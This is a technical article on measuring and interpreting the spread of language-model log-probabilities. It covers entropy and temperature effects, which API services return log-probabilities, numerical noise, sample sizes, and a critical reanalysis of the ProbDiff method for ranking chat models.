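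Anyone who can run the model locally can separate the two parts, because the software can output the full next-token distribution at every position. These distributions give hᵢ for each response and the varentropies that determine the noise. If nearly all of a small spread is noise, the responses had similar average entropies, and the spread depends mainly on length and varentropy. The calculation is only approximate if the interface returns just the 20 most probable tokens.

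### Whether stronger models have sharper distributions

The explanation also assumes that stronger models give their tokens higher probabilities. Yang and colleagues provide a way to check this with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average token entropy. It measures the effective number of possible next tokens, so a value of 1 would mean that only one token was possible.

They measured it on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, along with each model's accuracy and how much the accuracy of single answers varied over repeated draws from the model's samples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

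| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5 | 16.37 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 78.0 | 27.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 66.3 | 27.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0 | 31.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 54.0 | 36.41 |

Among the three models with 8 billion parameters, a lower branching factor goes with higher accuracy and steadier results, but this pattern does not hold across model sizes. The DeepSeek model has the lowest branching factor in the table, but its accuracy is 12 points lower than Llama-3-70B-Instruct's and varies more. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same branching factor but differ by 15 points in accuracy. Yang and colleagues find that post-training lowers the branching factor more than model size does, so a comparison that mixes pretrained and chat models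 partly measures differences in training.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, looked at model size more directly. They had four families of mainly pretrained models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of each model's own text with its log loss, the average surprise of human-written text under the model. The two should ideally match, but the entropy rose above the log loss as the text grew longer because the models' small errors accumulated.

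On Wikipedia passages and stories, the excess entropy from accumulated errors barely fell as models grew. The fitted exponent was about −0.05, which means that a model ten times as large has only about 11% less excess entropy. On programs the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the excess. The assumption can still partly hold, because a larger model usually has a lower log loss and so can have lower entropy overall, but the gain in sharpness depends on the task.

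Yang and colleagues observed the opposite trend within a text. The branching factor usually fell as the output grew longer, in both pretrained and chat models. The decoding settings may explain much of this. In most of their experiments, they cut off the least likely tokens with top-p sampling and measured the entropy of what remained. Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens derail long texts, and top-p sampling removes many of these tokens. The measured entropy therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model.

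Even very sharp token distributions don't make long answers deterministic. A branching factor of 1.23 over 100 tokens corresponds to 1.23¹⁰⁰, or about a billion, equally likely answers. Mudireddy and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B had memorized a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* so well that it gave each correct next token a probability of about 99% on average. They estimate that the model would still depart from the original after about 100 tokens if it generated the passage by sampling. At exactly 99% per token, the chance of getting 100 tokens right in a row is 37%.

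Many of those billion answers would differ only in wording, and neither the entropy nor the spread can show whether they all reach the same conclusion.

### Sharp distributions, greedy decoding and repeatable output

"Deterministic" can describe the model's probabilities, the rule for choosing tokens, or the behaviour of the whole system. Xia and colleagues' explanation is about the probabilities. They say the model has a sharp distribution, with most of the probability on a few options.

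Greedy decoding picks tokens deterministically even when 100 tokens are exactly tied for most probable, because the software typically takes the first in its list. Identical greedy answers across repeated runs therefore don't show how sharp the distribution was.

Output is repeatable if running the system again gives the same text. Sampling can be repeatable, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, because the random numbers come from an algorithm with a starting value, the seed. Two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed will draw the same tokens, provided the numerical calculations also match. A tester who accidentally reuses one seed for all ten samples could get ten identical answers from distribution B and report a spread of zero. Greedy decoding on a commercial service, however, isn't always repeatable, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating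 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports, because small numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

### What temperature does to the spread

At a low temperature, unlikely tokens rarely turn up in the responses, so the spread reflects the setting as well as the model.

Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-service program that decides whether to look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model's scores for these options are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 at every temperature. One can calculate the variance of the log-probabilities from these scores in two ways. The unadjusted variance uses the model's probabilities at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature, while the adjusted variance uses the probabilities calculated after dividing the scores by the sampling temperature.

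| Temperature | Probability of the top option | Variance, unadjusted | Variance, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

In the unadjusted column, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the variance to about a hundredth. The same model now picks the top option in nearly every draw. Someone who sampled one model at 0.2 and another at 1 could easily mistake the difference in variance for a difference in ability.

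In the adjusted column, by contrast, the variance rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5. Dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles the gaps between the log-probabilities, which multiplies the variance of any given set of draws by four. This outweighs the effect of having fewer unlikely draws. At 0.2, unlikely draws are so rare that the variance falls despite the wider gaps. At 2, the curve is flatter than at 1 for the opposite reason, because the four options are closer to equally likely.

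The unadjusted variance can also rise as the temperature falls. If the top answer starts with a probability of 0.1 and 90 others have 0.01 each, lowering the temperature slightly makes the top answer common enough to raise the variance. Both the adjusted and unadjusted variance approach zero as the temperature does.

A lower temperature doesn't improve the model's probabilities either. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 reduced the entropy of the generated text but increased the log loss on human text, because the adjusted probabilities were too low for some of the things people write.

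### Reading the spread together with the entropy

The spread needs a second number beside it, preferably average token entropy if the full distributions are available. Otherwise, the negative of the average mean log-probability will do, as long as the software sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. "High" and "low" make sense only relative to another model on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, similar answer lengths and, ideally, the same tokenizer.

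- If entropy and spread are both low, the model has a sharp distribution and its responses are about equally probable. This is the case that Xia and colleagues' explanation describes. Short answers will often be identical, but they can be identically wrong.
- If entropy is high and spread is low, the model is choosing among many options of similar probability, or the answers are long enough for the token noise to have averaged out. The flat curve is no sign of determinism.
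- If entropy is low and spread is high, look for one or two improbable responses among otherwise similar ones, as with the rare answer in distribution A. More samples will show whether they are flukes.
- If both are high, the model may be mixing a common answer with many rare ones, or switching between approaches with different average entropies. Reading the responses is the quickest way to find out which.

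## Collecting responses and their log-probabilities

To compute any of these measures, a tester needs sampled answers and the log-probability of each token in them. Many of the strongest chat models no longer come with log-probabilities, so testers first need to find out which models they can compare.

### Which services return log-probabilities

The table shows what five services offered between October and December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and *Using GPT-6*, xAI's *Chat Completions*, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* and the documentation of Together AI, which hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The limit for Google comes from the manual of the software library LangChain.

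| Service | Alternatives per token | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 | Only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't |
| Google | Up to 20 | Not for Gemini 3 models |
| xAI | Up to 8 | Not for Grok 4.20 or newer |
| Anthropic | None | The OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the request |
| Together AI | Up to 20 | None stated |

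Providers can withdraw access to log-probabilities without notice. Google introduced them on Vertex AI in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example (*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). In April 2026, *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) still listed Gemini "version 2.0 and later" as a source of log-probabilities. But when J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newest models returned none, the reply was that this was intended (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). In another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users describe requests that worked one day and failed the next.

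xAI and Anthropic ignore requests for log-probabilities and return an ordinary answer without an error message. Support can also be partial. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users got the log-probability of the chosen token from several GPT-5 models but a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. The chosen token's log-probability is enough to calculate the variances but not entropy, as Pawar and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. A trial request to every model can reveal these limits before data collection begins.

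*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Log-probabilities were returned by 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints (23%), where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many services hide those steps. In an example from xAI's documentation, a model answers "What is 101*3?" with 9 visible tokens after 94 reasoning tokens. OpenAI provides log-probabilities only for the visible message, and its GPT-6 models return them only with reasoning switched off. Results collected that way are weak evidence of how the same model performs with reasoning on.

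Log-probabilities for a visible answer that follows hidden reasoning would be hard to interpret anyway, because they are conditional on that reasoning. The probability of answer a to question x is a sum over every possible reasoning text r:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

Suppose a model is asked when *The Origin of Species* appeared. Half of its reasoning texts conclude 1859 and half conclude 1861, and the model then writes the year it reached with probability 0.99. Almost every sampled answer will have a log-probability of about −0.01, so the spread will be close to zero even though the answers are split evenly between the two years.

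With an open-weight reasoning model, the tester can record the reasoning and score it along with the answer. Open weights also give the tester the full next-token distribution at every position and let them score any text, including text that another model wrote. The weights also stay the same from month to month. However, the tester has to supply the hardware and leave out the strongest closed models.

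### Prompts and the chat template

Each answer should come from a new conversation, because a model may copy an earlier answer that is still in its input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that retrieved documents, stored memories and the list of available tools are also part of the input. If any of these changes between calls, the tester is no longer repeating the same prompt. The simplest approach is to switch them off and give all models the same system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation), or none.

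Chat models are post-trained on conversations in a particular layout, and a chat template adds the markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Testers who run the weights themselves should use the developer's template, because without it the model may continue the question as if it were part of a document. Commercial services apply the template themselves and may add instructions that the tester never sees.

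The length limit should be high enough for answers to end naturally. The response usually includes a finish reason, and the value "length" means the limit cut the answer off. The spread already depends on answer length, and mixing complete and cut-off answers would add another difference in length.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature 1 with no truncation (no top-p or similar cut-off) is the natural setting for testing Xia and colleagues' hypothesis. The answers then come from the model's own distribution, and their average surprise estimates its entropy. However, rare tokens occasionally derail a long answer at this setting, and few products use it. A product's own settings are better for studying how that product behaves, but the results then depend on the settings as well as the model.

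It's a mistake to sample at one temperature and unknowingly score at another. Chauvin and colleagues define log-probabilities as the values at temperature 1, but some software may not. If a service samples at 0.5 and reports values for temperature 1, the spread is usually too small, as in the customer-service example. Scoring the answers again doesn't help, because the unlikely answers were never sampled.

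To check whether the software reports log-probabilities from before or after the temperature is applied, one can request the first response token for the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 0.5 and compare the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two candidates. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" and "the" have log-probabilities of −0.82 and −1.11 at temperature 1, a gap of 0.29. If the gap is still 0.29 at temperature 0.5, the values are from before the temperature is applied, and if it doubles to 0.58, they are from after. Converting adjusted values back requires the whole distribution, because the probabilities over the vocabulary must add up to 1.

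Some services also restrict or change sampling settings. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests to GPT-6 models when reasoning is on. Anthropic's compatibility layer treats any temperature above 1 as 1.

### Sampling and rescoring

The tester should request the log-probabilities in the same call as the answer. Berry's tool, which displays two models' answers side by side, sends the prompt again to get the log-probabilities, so they belong to a new generation, which is likely to be a different text at any temperature above zero. OpenAI's newer models also don't support the parameter for generating several answers in one call, so collecting ten answers takes ten calls.

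Rescoring means computing the log-probabilities of a finished text by feeding it back to the model. It is necessary for ProbDiff's revised answers, for text from another source and for answers that came without log-probabilities. With open weights it takes one pass through the model:

1. Put the prompt into the chat template and append the answer, using the original token numbers if possible. Splitting the text into tokens again can produce a different sequence from the one the model generated.
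2. Run the model over the whole sequence without generating anything. The scores at each position give the distribution for the next token.
3. Apply softmax at temperature 1 and look up the log-probability of the token that actually comes next.
4. Add up the values for the answer only, leaving out the prompt. Decide whether the marker that ends the turn counts as part of the answer, and do the same for every model.

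One can check the code by rescoring some answers that the model generated at temperature 1 and comparing the results with the log-probabilities recorded during generation. The two should agree apart from small numerical differences. A large discrepancy usually means a wrong template or values shifted by one position.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Together AI advises against comparing log-probabilities across model families, and differences between tokenizers are one reason. A token that completes a word is often nearly certain. In Together AI's example, the token " York" has a log-probability of −0.000002 after "New". A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces adds many of these near-zero values.

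Suppose one tokenizer splits each of another tokenizer's tokens in two, and the second piece always has probability 1 given the first. Each response's mean log-probability is then halved, and the variance across responses falls to a quarter. The finer tokenizer therefore makes the model look steadier even though its answers are the same.

Dividing the total by the text's byte count instead of its token count removes this effect, because the same text has the same number of bytes for every model. Together AI returns the raw bytes of each token, so they are easy to count. For the within-response variance, the tester can sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word before computing the variance. Neither correction removes differences in style or length between the models' answers.

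### How much the numbers change from run to run

Even with identical text and settings, log-probabilities vary slightly between runs. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei. They ran ten MMLU questions 50 times each, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 filled with other MMLU questions. They compared the ten most probable tokens at each position, stopping where any run produced a different token.

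For about 90% of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and for roughly 1% the variation reached 5%. The first figure mostly reflects tokens the models would rarely have chosen, since about 90% of the tokens had probabilities below 0.1. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. It grew with batch size but hardly depended on the chip or the model. Four versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

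Fu and colleagues explain the pattern by softmax. The raw scores varied by about the same amount for all tokens, but softmax turns a change in score into a very small change in probability when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For log-probabilities, though, this protection exists only near 1. If a token's score rises by a small amount δ and the others stay the same, its log-probability rises by about (1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.05:

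| Probability of the token | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

So the unlikely tokens, which have the most influence on a variance of log-probabilities, are also the noisiest on that scale.

This noise is a minor problem when answers differ because of sampling. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 per token and were independent between tokens, it would add a standard deviation of 0.005 to the mean log-probability of a 100-token answer. Random sampling contributes 0.10 if the varentropy is 1 per token. The noise matters more for greedy decoding and for small differences such as the revision gap. A tester with open weights can reduce it by processing one request at a time or by using 32-bit numbers, which double the memory the weights need. Neither is possible on a commercial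 service, and OpenAI has deprecated its seed parameter, which never guaranteed identical output.

Commercial models can also change during a study. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the changes were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed the details of any change. The true number may be higher, because the test flagged a change only if the average log-probabilities moved by more than 1.0, a large shift compared with a spread of 0.01.

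At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of 20 endpoints changes during a week of data collection. Alternating between models, instead of finishing one before starting the next, makes such a change easier to notice. The "x" probe can also run throughout collection, since a year of hourly requests would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

### How many answers to sample

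A variance needs more data than an average. If the mean log-probabilities follow a roughly normal distribution, the relative standard error of a variance from n answers is

√(2/(n − 1))

This is twice the relative error of a standard deviation, for which Fu and colleagues give the formula. The table's last column shows where 95% of the estimates would fall if the true variance were 1.

| Answers per prompt | Relative standard error | 95% of estimates |
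|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.69 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.55 to 1.58 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.74 to 1.30 |

Three answers, the number Kumar used, are far too few to estimate the variance for a single prompt. Even with ten answers from each of two models, one variance has to be about four times the other before a standard test at the 5% level shows that they differ. With 100 answers from each, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough.

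These figures understate the error if a few answers are much less probable than the rest. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. If it is 9, the error with ten answers is 91% instead of 47%.

Averaging over prompts greatly reduces the error when comparing models. If K prompts have the same true variance, the relative error of the average is √(2/(K(n − 1))), where n is the number of answers per prompt. With the 80 questions of MT-Bench, that is 11% for three answers each and 5% for ten. Real prompts have different variances, so the tester should also resample the prompts to see how much the result depends on the choice of questions. Someone who wants to know whether to trust the model on one particular question can't average over prompts, so they need dozens of answers to that question.

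### What to report

- The exact model version, the provider and the dates of access. For open weights, also the software version, numerical precision and batch size.
- The prompts, the system message and the chat template, and whether reasoning or tools were on.
- Temperature, truncation, length limit and seeds, and whether the log-probabilities include the effect of temperature and truncation.
- The number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, and how many answers failed or hit the length limit.
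- The formula for the spread, including whether it divides by n or n − 1 and by tokens or bytes, and whether reasoning tokens and the end marker count.
- Whether the log-probabilities came with the answers or from rescoring, and how closely the two agreed in a check.
- The average answer length and the average log-probability or entropy, next to the spread.
- A confidence interval, and the result of sending the same probe at the start and end of data collection.

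## Comparing models by having each revise its own answers

ProbDiff measures how much less probable an answer becomes when the model that wrote it revises it. The smaller the drop, the higher the method ranks the model. Xia and colleagues published ProbDiff in August 2024 and tested it on chat models such as Llama 2 and Qwen-14B, which are long out of date. Their experiments still matter as the original evidence that probability spread can rank models, and they published enough numbers for others to recompute many of the results.

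### The idea from DetectGPT

The expectation that rewriting lowers probability comes from research on detecting machine-written text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed that a passage sampled from a model lies near a local peak of that model's log-probability, so most small edits make it less probable. Small edits to human-written text may raise or lower its probability.

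In one test, language models received the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and wrote the rest at temperature 1. T5, a model that fills gaps in text, then made 100 edited versions of each passage by replacing random two-word stretches until 15% of the words had changed. The drop in log-probability from the original to the average edited version was usually larger for machine-written articles than for human ones. Across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, a detector based on this drop had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method of its kind.

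The large number of edits has a mathematical purpose. Let f(x) be the log-probability of a text x, and treat an edit as a small step z. Then, approximately,

f(x + z) − f(x) ≈ z f′(x) + ½ z² f″(x)

The first term is the slope at x and the second is the curvature, which is negative at a peak. If the edits go equally in all directions, the slope terms cancel on average and only the curvature is left. Mitchell and colleagues use a version of this argument in many dimensions to interpret their measure, and they found that detection kept improving up to about 100 edits. A single edit doesn't cancel the slope, least of all when the editor is trying to achieve something, such as a better answer. (*Fast-DetectGPT*, a successor, avoids the repeated scoring. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) works with the conditional probabilities of individual tokens instead of rewriting the passage.)

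ProbDiff keeps the comparison between a text and its rewritten version but changes nearly everything else:

| | DetectGPT | ProbDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a given model wrote a passage | Find out which of two models is better |
| Editor | T5, a separate model | The tested model itself |
| Edit | Random two-word replacements | A rewrite meant to improve the answer, or no change |
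| Edited versions per text | 100 | One final revision |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 in the main tests | Usually 0.7 for the answer and 0.1 for the revision |

The most important difference from DetectGPT is that the model revises its own answer. The revision is also text that the model generated, so by DetectGPT's reasoning it might lie near its own probability peak. There would then be no particular reason for it to be less probable than the first answer.

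Mitchell and colleagues also did not claim that better models have lower peaks. Xia and colleagues added that claim. One result from Mitchell and colleagues is weak evidence for it, since the AUROC on Wikipedia paragraphs fell from 0.99 for GPT-2, the smallest model, to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX, the largest. But on news articles it fell only to 0.95, and the AUROC also depends on how edits affect human text.

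### The algorithm

For each prompt, ProbDiff works as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt.
2. The model receives the prompt, its answer and an instruction to improve the answer. The instruction asks it to keep the length about the same and allows it to leave a good answer unchanged. This step can be repeated K times, each time with the latest version.
3. The tester computes the revision gap between the first answer and the last revision, scoring both after the original prompt alone.
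4. The prompt counts in the model's favour if the gap is at least −0.05.

The model's score, which Xia and colleagues call its confidence, is the share of prompts that pass step 4. They don't give the value of K in their experiments, but they call the revision the second round, which suggests that K was 1. A gap of −0.05 means that the typical (geometric mean) token probability fell by about 5%. For two 200-token texts, that is a difference of 10 in total log-probability.

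Their definition also allows a comparison of average gaps, but they report only the shares. Counting prevents one bizarre revision from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of the drop, so a gap of −0.06 counts the same as a gap of −3.

The printed Equation 1 is missing a logarithm and averages plain token probabilities, which could mislead someone who implements the method from the paper. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.80 in the first answer and 0.76 in the revision. The gap is −0.04 in plain probabilities, which passes, but −0.051 in log-probabilities, which fails. Xia and colleagues refer to log-probability throughout, so they almost certainly intended the logarithm.

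The second problem is the sign of the discrepancy. The paper defines the discrepancy as the revised value minus the first, and says a larger one means a weaker model. Taken literally, this makes a gap of +0.2 worse than one of −0.2, but the paper treats higher values as better when scoring answers, so "larger" must mean a larger drop.

### The two preliminary studies

Xia and colleagues first looked for signs that stronger models are more consistent. In their test of repeated answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 gave an identical second answer to four more questions than GPT-3.5 did, a difference of about 0.7 standard errors. GPT-4 gave an identical third answer to 20 questions and GPT-3.5 to 15, a difference of about one standard error. These differences are too small to establish that GPT-4 was more consistent.

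Consistency is also a doubtful sign of ability when a question has many good answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) illustrates this with imaginary models. One gives adequate answers that all differ in meaning, and it scores as maximally uncertain on a standard measure of uncertainty. Another mostly gives the same nonsensical answer and scores as fairly certain. Many MT-Bench questions ask for a piece of writing or a role play, and a capable model could easily give varied but adequate answers to these, as the first model does.

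The second study looked at probabilities directly. It compared Yi-34B-Chat, then the best open-weight model on AlpacaEval 2.0 (29.66% win rate), with WizardLM-70B (14.38%). Each model answered each of ten randomly chosen prompts 100 times, and Yi's log-probabilities formed the flatter curve. Xia and colleagues show this in a plot but give no variances, answer lengths or entropies, so readers can't tell whether the flatness comes from a sharp distribution or another cause. The 100 samples per prompt are plenty for estimating a variance, but with only two models, the better one would have the flatter curve half the time by chance.

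ProbDiff also depends on a further inference, that if the log-probability curve is flat across many answers, log-probability will drop only slightly around any one of them. This doesn't follow, because a model's answers could all have similar log-probabilities even if small changes to any one of them would lower its log-probability sharply.

Xia and colleagues explain flat curves by higher token probabilities, but these could also have the opposite effect because they leave less probability for alternatives. Suppose a sharp model gives "wrote" a probability of 0.99 and "penned" 0.001. Swapping the words lowers the log-probability by 6.9, or 0.069 per token in a 100-token answer, and the answer fails the −0.05 test. A less certain model with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 loses only 0.005 per token and passes. The sharp model may also be less likely to make the swap, so the net effect is hard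 to predict and depends on how the model revises.

### Fine-tuned versions of Qwen-14B-Chat

In the largest group of experiments, Xia and colleagues compared Qwen-14B-Chat with versions they had trained further on particular tasks. For translation and summarization, they used 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They also wrote 569 posts in the style of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform, using 469 for training and 100 for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that passed.

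| Task | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–English translation | 4.6 | 91.3 |
| German–English translation | 1.1 | 94.0 |
| Russian–English translation | 3.5 | 91.8 |
| Chinese–English translation | 8.1 | 91.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 21.5 | 67.1 |
| XSum summaries | 17.9 | 77.1 |
| Xiaohongshu posts | 64.0 | 90.0 |

The differences are far larger than sampling error would explain. Their meaning is less clear, because there are no quality ratings for translation and summarization to compare them with. Xia and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned versions were better. That is probably true, but German–English translation is unlikely to have improved nearly as much as the jump from 1.1% to 94.0% suggests.

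Narrow training could produce such a jump in another way. Because the revision request contains the original text, a model just trained on thousands of translation requests may treat it as another translation request and produce nearly the same translation again. The gap would then be close to zero whether the translation was good or bad. A count of unchanged answers would help test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

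AlignBench gives a better test, because its GPT-4 judge scored both versions. For this comparison, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen on 10,245 examples that GPT-4 had written. Each cell below gives the original version first and the fine-tuned version second. The last column comes from an additional run in which the model revised its answers at the same temperature it had used to write them.

| Category | GPT-4 score | ProbDiff, revision at 0.1 (%) | ProbDiff, same temperature (%) |
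|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 6.28 / 6.27 | 20.2 / 25.0 | 20.2 / 25.0 |
| Mathematics | 4.89 / 5.85 | 18.9 / 48.6 | 18.9 / 48.6 |
| Fundamental language | 7.00 / 7.15 | 15.9 / 43.5 | 15.9 / 43.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.66 / 7.12 | 31.6 / 62.1 | 31.6 / 62.1 |
| Writing | 6.56 / 7.00 | 62.7 / 52.0 | 38.7 / 44.0 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.17 / 5.83 | 13.8 / 27.6 | 10.3 / 27.6 |
| Role play | 6.47 / 7.16 | 53.4 / 60.3 | 25.9 / 43.1 |
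| Open-ended questions | 6.74 / 6.89 | 42.1 / 34.2 | 13.2 / 28.9 |

Overall, both GPT-4 and ProbDiff score the fine-tuned version higher. By category, with revision at 0.1, they favor the same version in only four of eight cases. CritiqueLLM, a model trained as a judge, matches ProbDiff in three of the eight categories and GPT-4 in seven. Yet Xia and colleagues describe their method as consistent with both judges in most instances. Always choosing the fine-tuned version would have matched GPT-4 in six categories.

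The count is a slightly harsh measure of ProbDiff, because most of its category differences are small. Only the differences for mathematics, fundamental language and logical reasoning exceed two standard errors, and GPT-4's judgments favor the same version in all three. But three categories from a comparison of two versions of one model are not much evidence that the methods agree.

### The effect of the revision temperature

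The last column of the table also suggests that ProbDiff went wrong on writing and open-ended questions because the answers and revisions were generated at different temperatures. AlignBench uses a temperature of 0.7 for writing, role play and open-ended questions and 0.1 for the rest, so the main experiment compared answers at 0.7 with revisions at 0.1 in the first three categories. When the revision temperature was also 0.7, the fine-tuned version came out ahead in every category.

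A low revision temperature raises the gap even if the answer doesn't improve, because it favours likelier tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, suppose the revision is simply a new draw. Scored at temperature 1, words drawn at temperature 0.7 have an average log-probability of −1.11, and words drawn at 0.1 have −0.84. If every token were a choice like this, the gap would rise by 0.27, more than five times the threshold. The rise is smaller when the model is more certain, only about 0.09 for a choice between options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

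The AlignBench results fit this pattern. On writing tasks, lowering the revision temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 raised the original version's share by 24 points and the fine-tuned version's by 8, which reversed their order. Xia and colleagues nevertheless recommend a low revision temperature, saying the results are more stable.

In another run, every revision used a temperature of 0.7. For writing, role play and open-ended questions, the matched run used the same setting, so the two runs should differ only by chance in these categories. The original model's share for writing was 38.7% in one run and 26.7% in the other, and the fine-tuned model's share for role play was 43.1% and 51.7%. These differences are as large as some of those that decide which version wins a category, so the winner may change from run to run.

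The wording of the revision instruction also affects the results. A simpler instruction, asking the model only to make the response better, raised the original version's overall share from 32.2% to 43.8%. This 11.6-point increase is almost as large as the 13.5-point gap between the two versions in the main experiment. The fine-tuned version still had the higher overall share, at 52.7%, but shares from different instructions can't be compared with each other.

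The threshold has a similar effect. At 0, the fine-tuned version wins all eight categories, which agrees with GPT-4's results in six. ProbDiff and GPT-4 agree in four categories at −0.05 and three at −0.1. ProbDiff runs without a judge, but Xia and colleagues chose the −0.05 threshold after comparing the results with GPT-4's and noting that a threshold of 0 sharply reduced the original model's shares in some categories.

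### Four models on two benchmarks

In the experiment most relevant to ranking, Xia and colleagues compared their results for four chat models from different developers with the models' results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. Yi had no official MT-Bench score, so they obtained one by following the benchmark's procedure.

| Model | ProbDiff, AlpacaEval (%) | Official win rate (%) | ProbDiff, MT-Bench (%) | MT-Bench score |
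|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | 6.33 | 29.66 | 17.50 | 7.58 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 5.47 | 15.98 | 20.00 | 7.89 |
| WizardLM-70B | 4.60 | 14.38 | 30.63 | 7.71 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 2.61 | 13.87 | 7.50 | 6.86 |

The paper's discussion mixes up MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. It gives the MT-Bench ranking twice, first describing ProbDiff's ranking as a perfect match and then as slightly different. The perfect match is on AlpacaEval, where the ProbDiff and benchmark rankings are both Yi, Tulu, WizardLM, Llama 2. The dataset description makes the same mistake, attributing AlpacaEval's 805 questions to MT-Bench.

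The perfect order could be due to chance. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a meaningless score would get the order right once in 24 tries on average. The margins are also small, since the shares correspond to about 51, 44, 37 and 21 passing answers out of 805 prompts.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval: Yi over Tulu | 0.9 | 0.7 |
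| AlpacaEval: Tulu over WizardLM | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| AlpacaEval: WizardLM over Llama 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| MT-Bench: WizardLM over Tulu | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| MT-Bench: WizardLM over Yi | 13.1 | 2.8 |
| MT-Bench: Yi over Llama 2 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

Seven answers separate Yi from Tulu and another seven separate Tulu from WizardLM. A different set of 805 prompts could easily have changed the order of these three. (The standard errors treat the models' results as independent. All four models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would need the results for each prompt.)

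On MT-Bench, 30.63% is 49 of 160, so the experiment must have scored both turns of the 80 conversations. ProbDiff ranks the models in the same order as the GPT-4 scores, except that it puts WizardLM ahead of Tulu. The reversal is about two standard errors, or somewhat less if the two turns of a conversation tend to pass or fail together. A random order would match the GPT-4 order at least this closely one time in six.

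Some of these results favour ProbDiff. It ranks Llama 2 last on both benchmarks, as the official scores do, by margins that are hard to explain by chance. Yi drops from first on AlpacaEval to third on MT-Bench in both the official scores and the ProbDiff shares. A score that reflected only a fixed trait of each model would not show this drop.

But WizardLM's lead over Yi on MT-Bench does not fit the theory well. Yi had the flatter curve in the preliminary study, yet it does worse than WizardLM by nearly three standard errors on the measure that is supposed to stand in for flatness. The curves came from AlpacaEval prompts, so Yi's might be less flat on MT-Bench. Alternatively, the revision gap may measure something different from the spread across responses. Xia and colleagues do not report both measures for all four models on the same prompts, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

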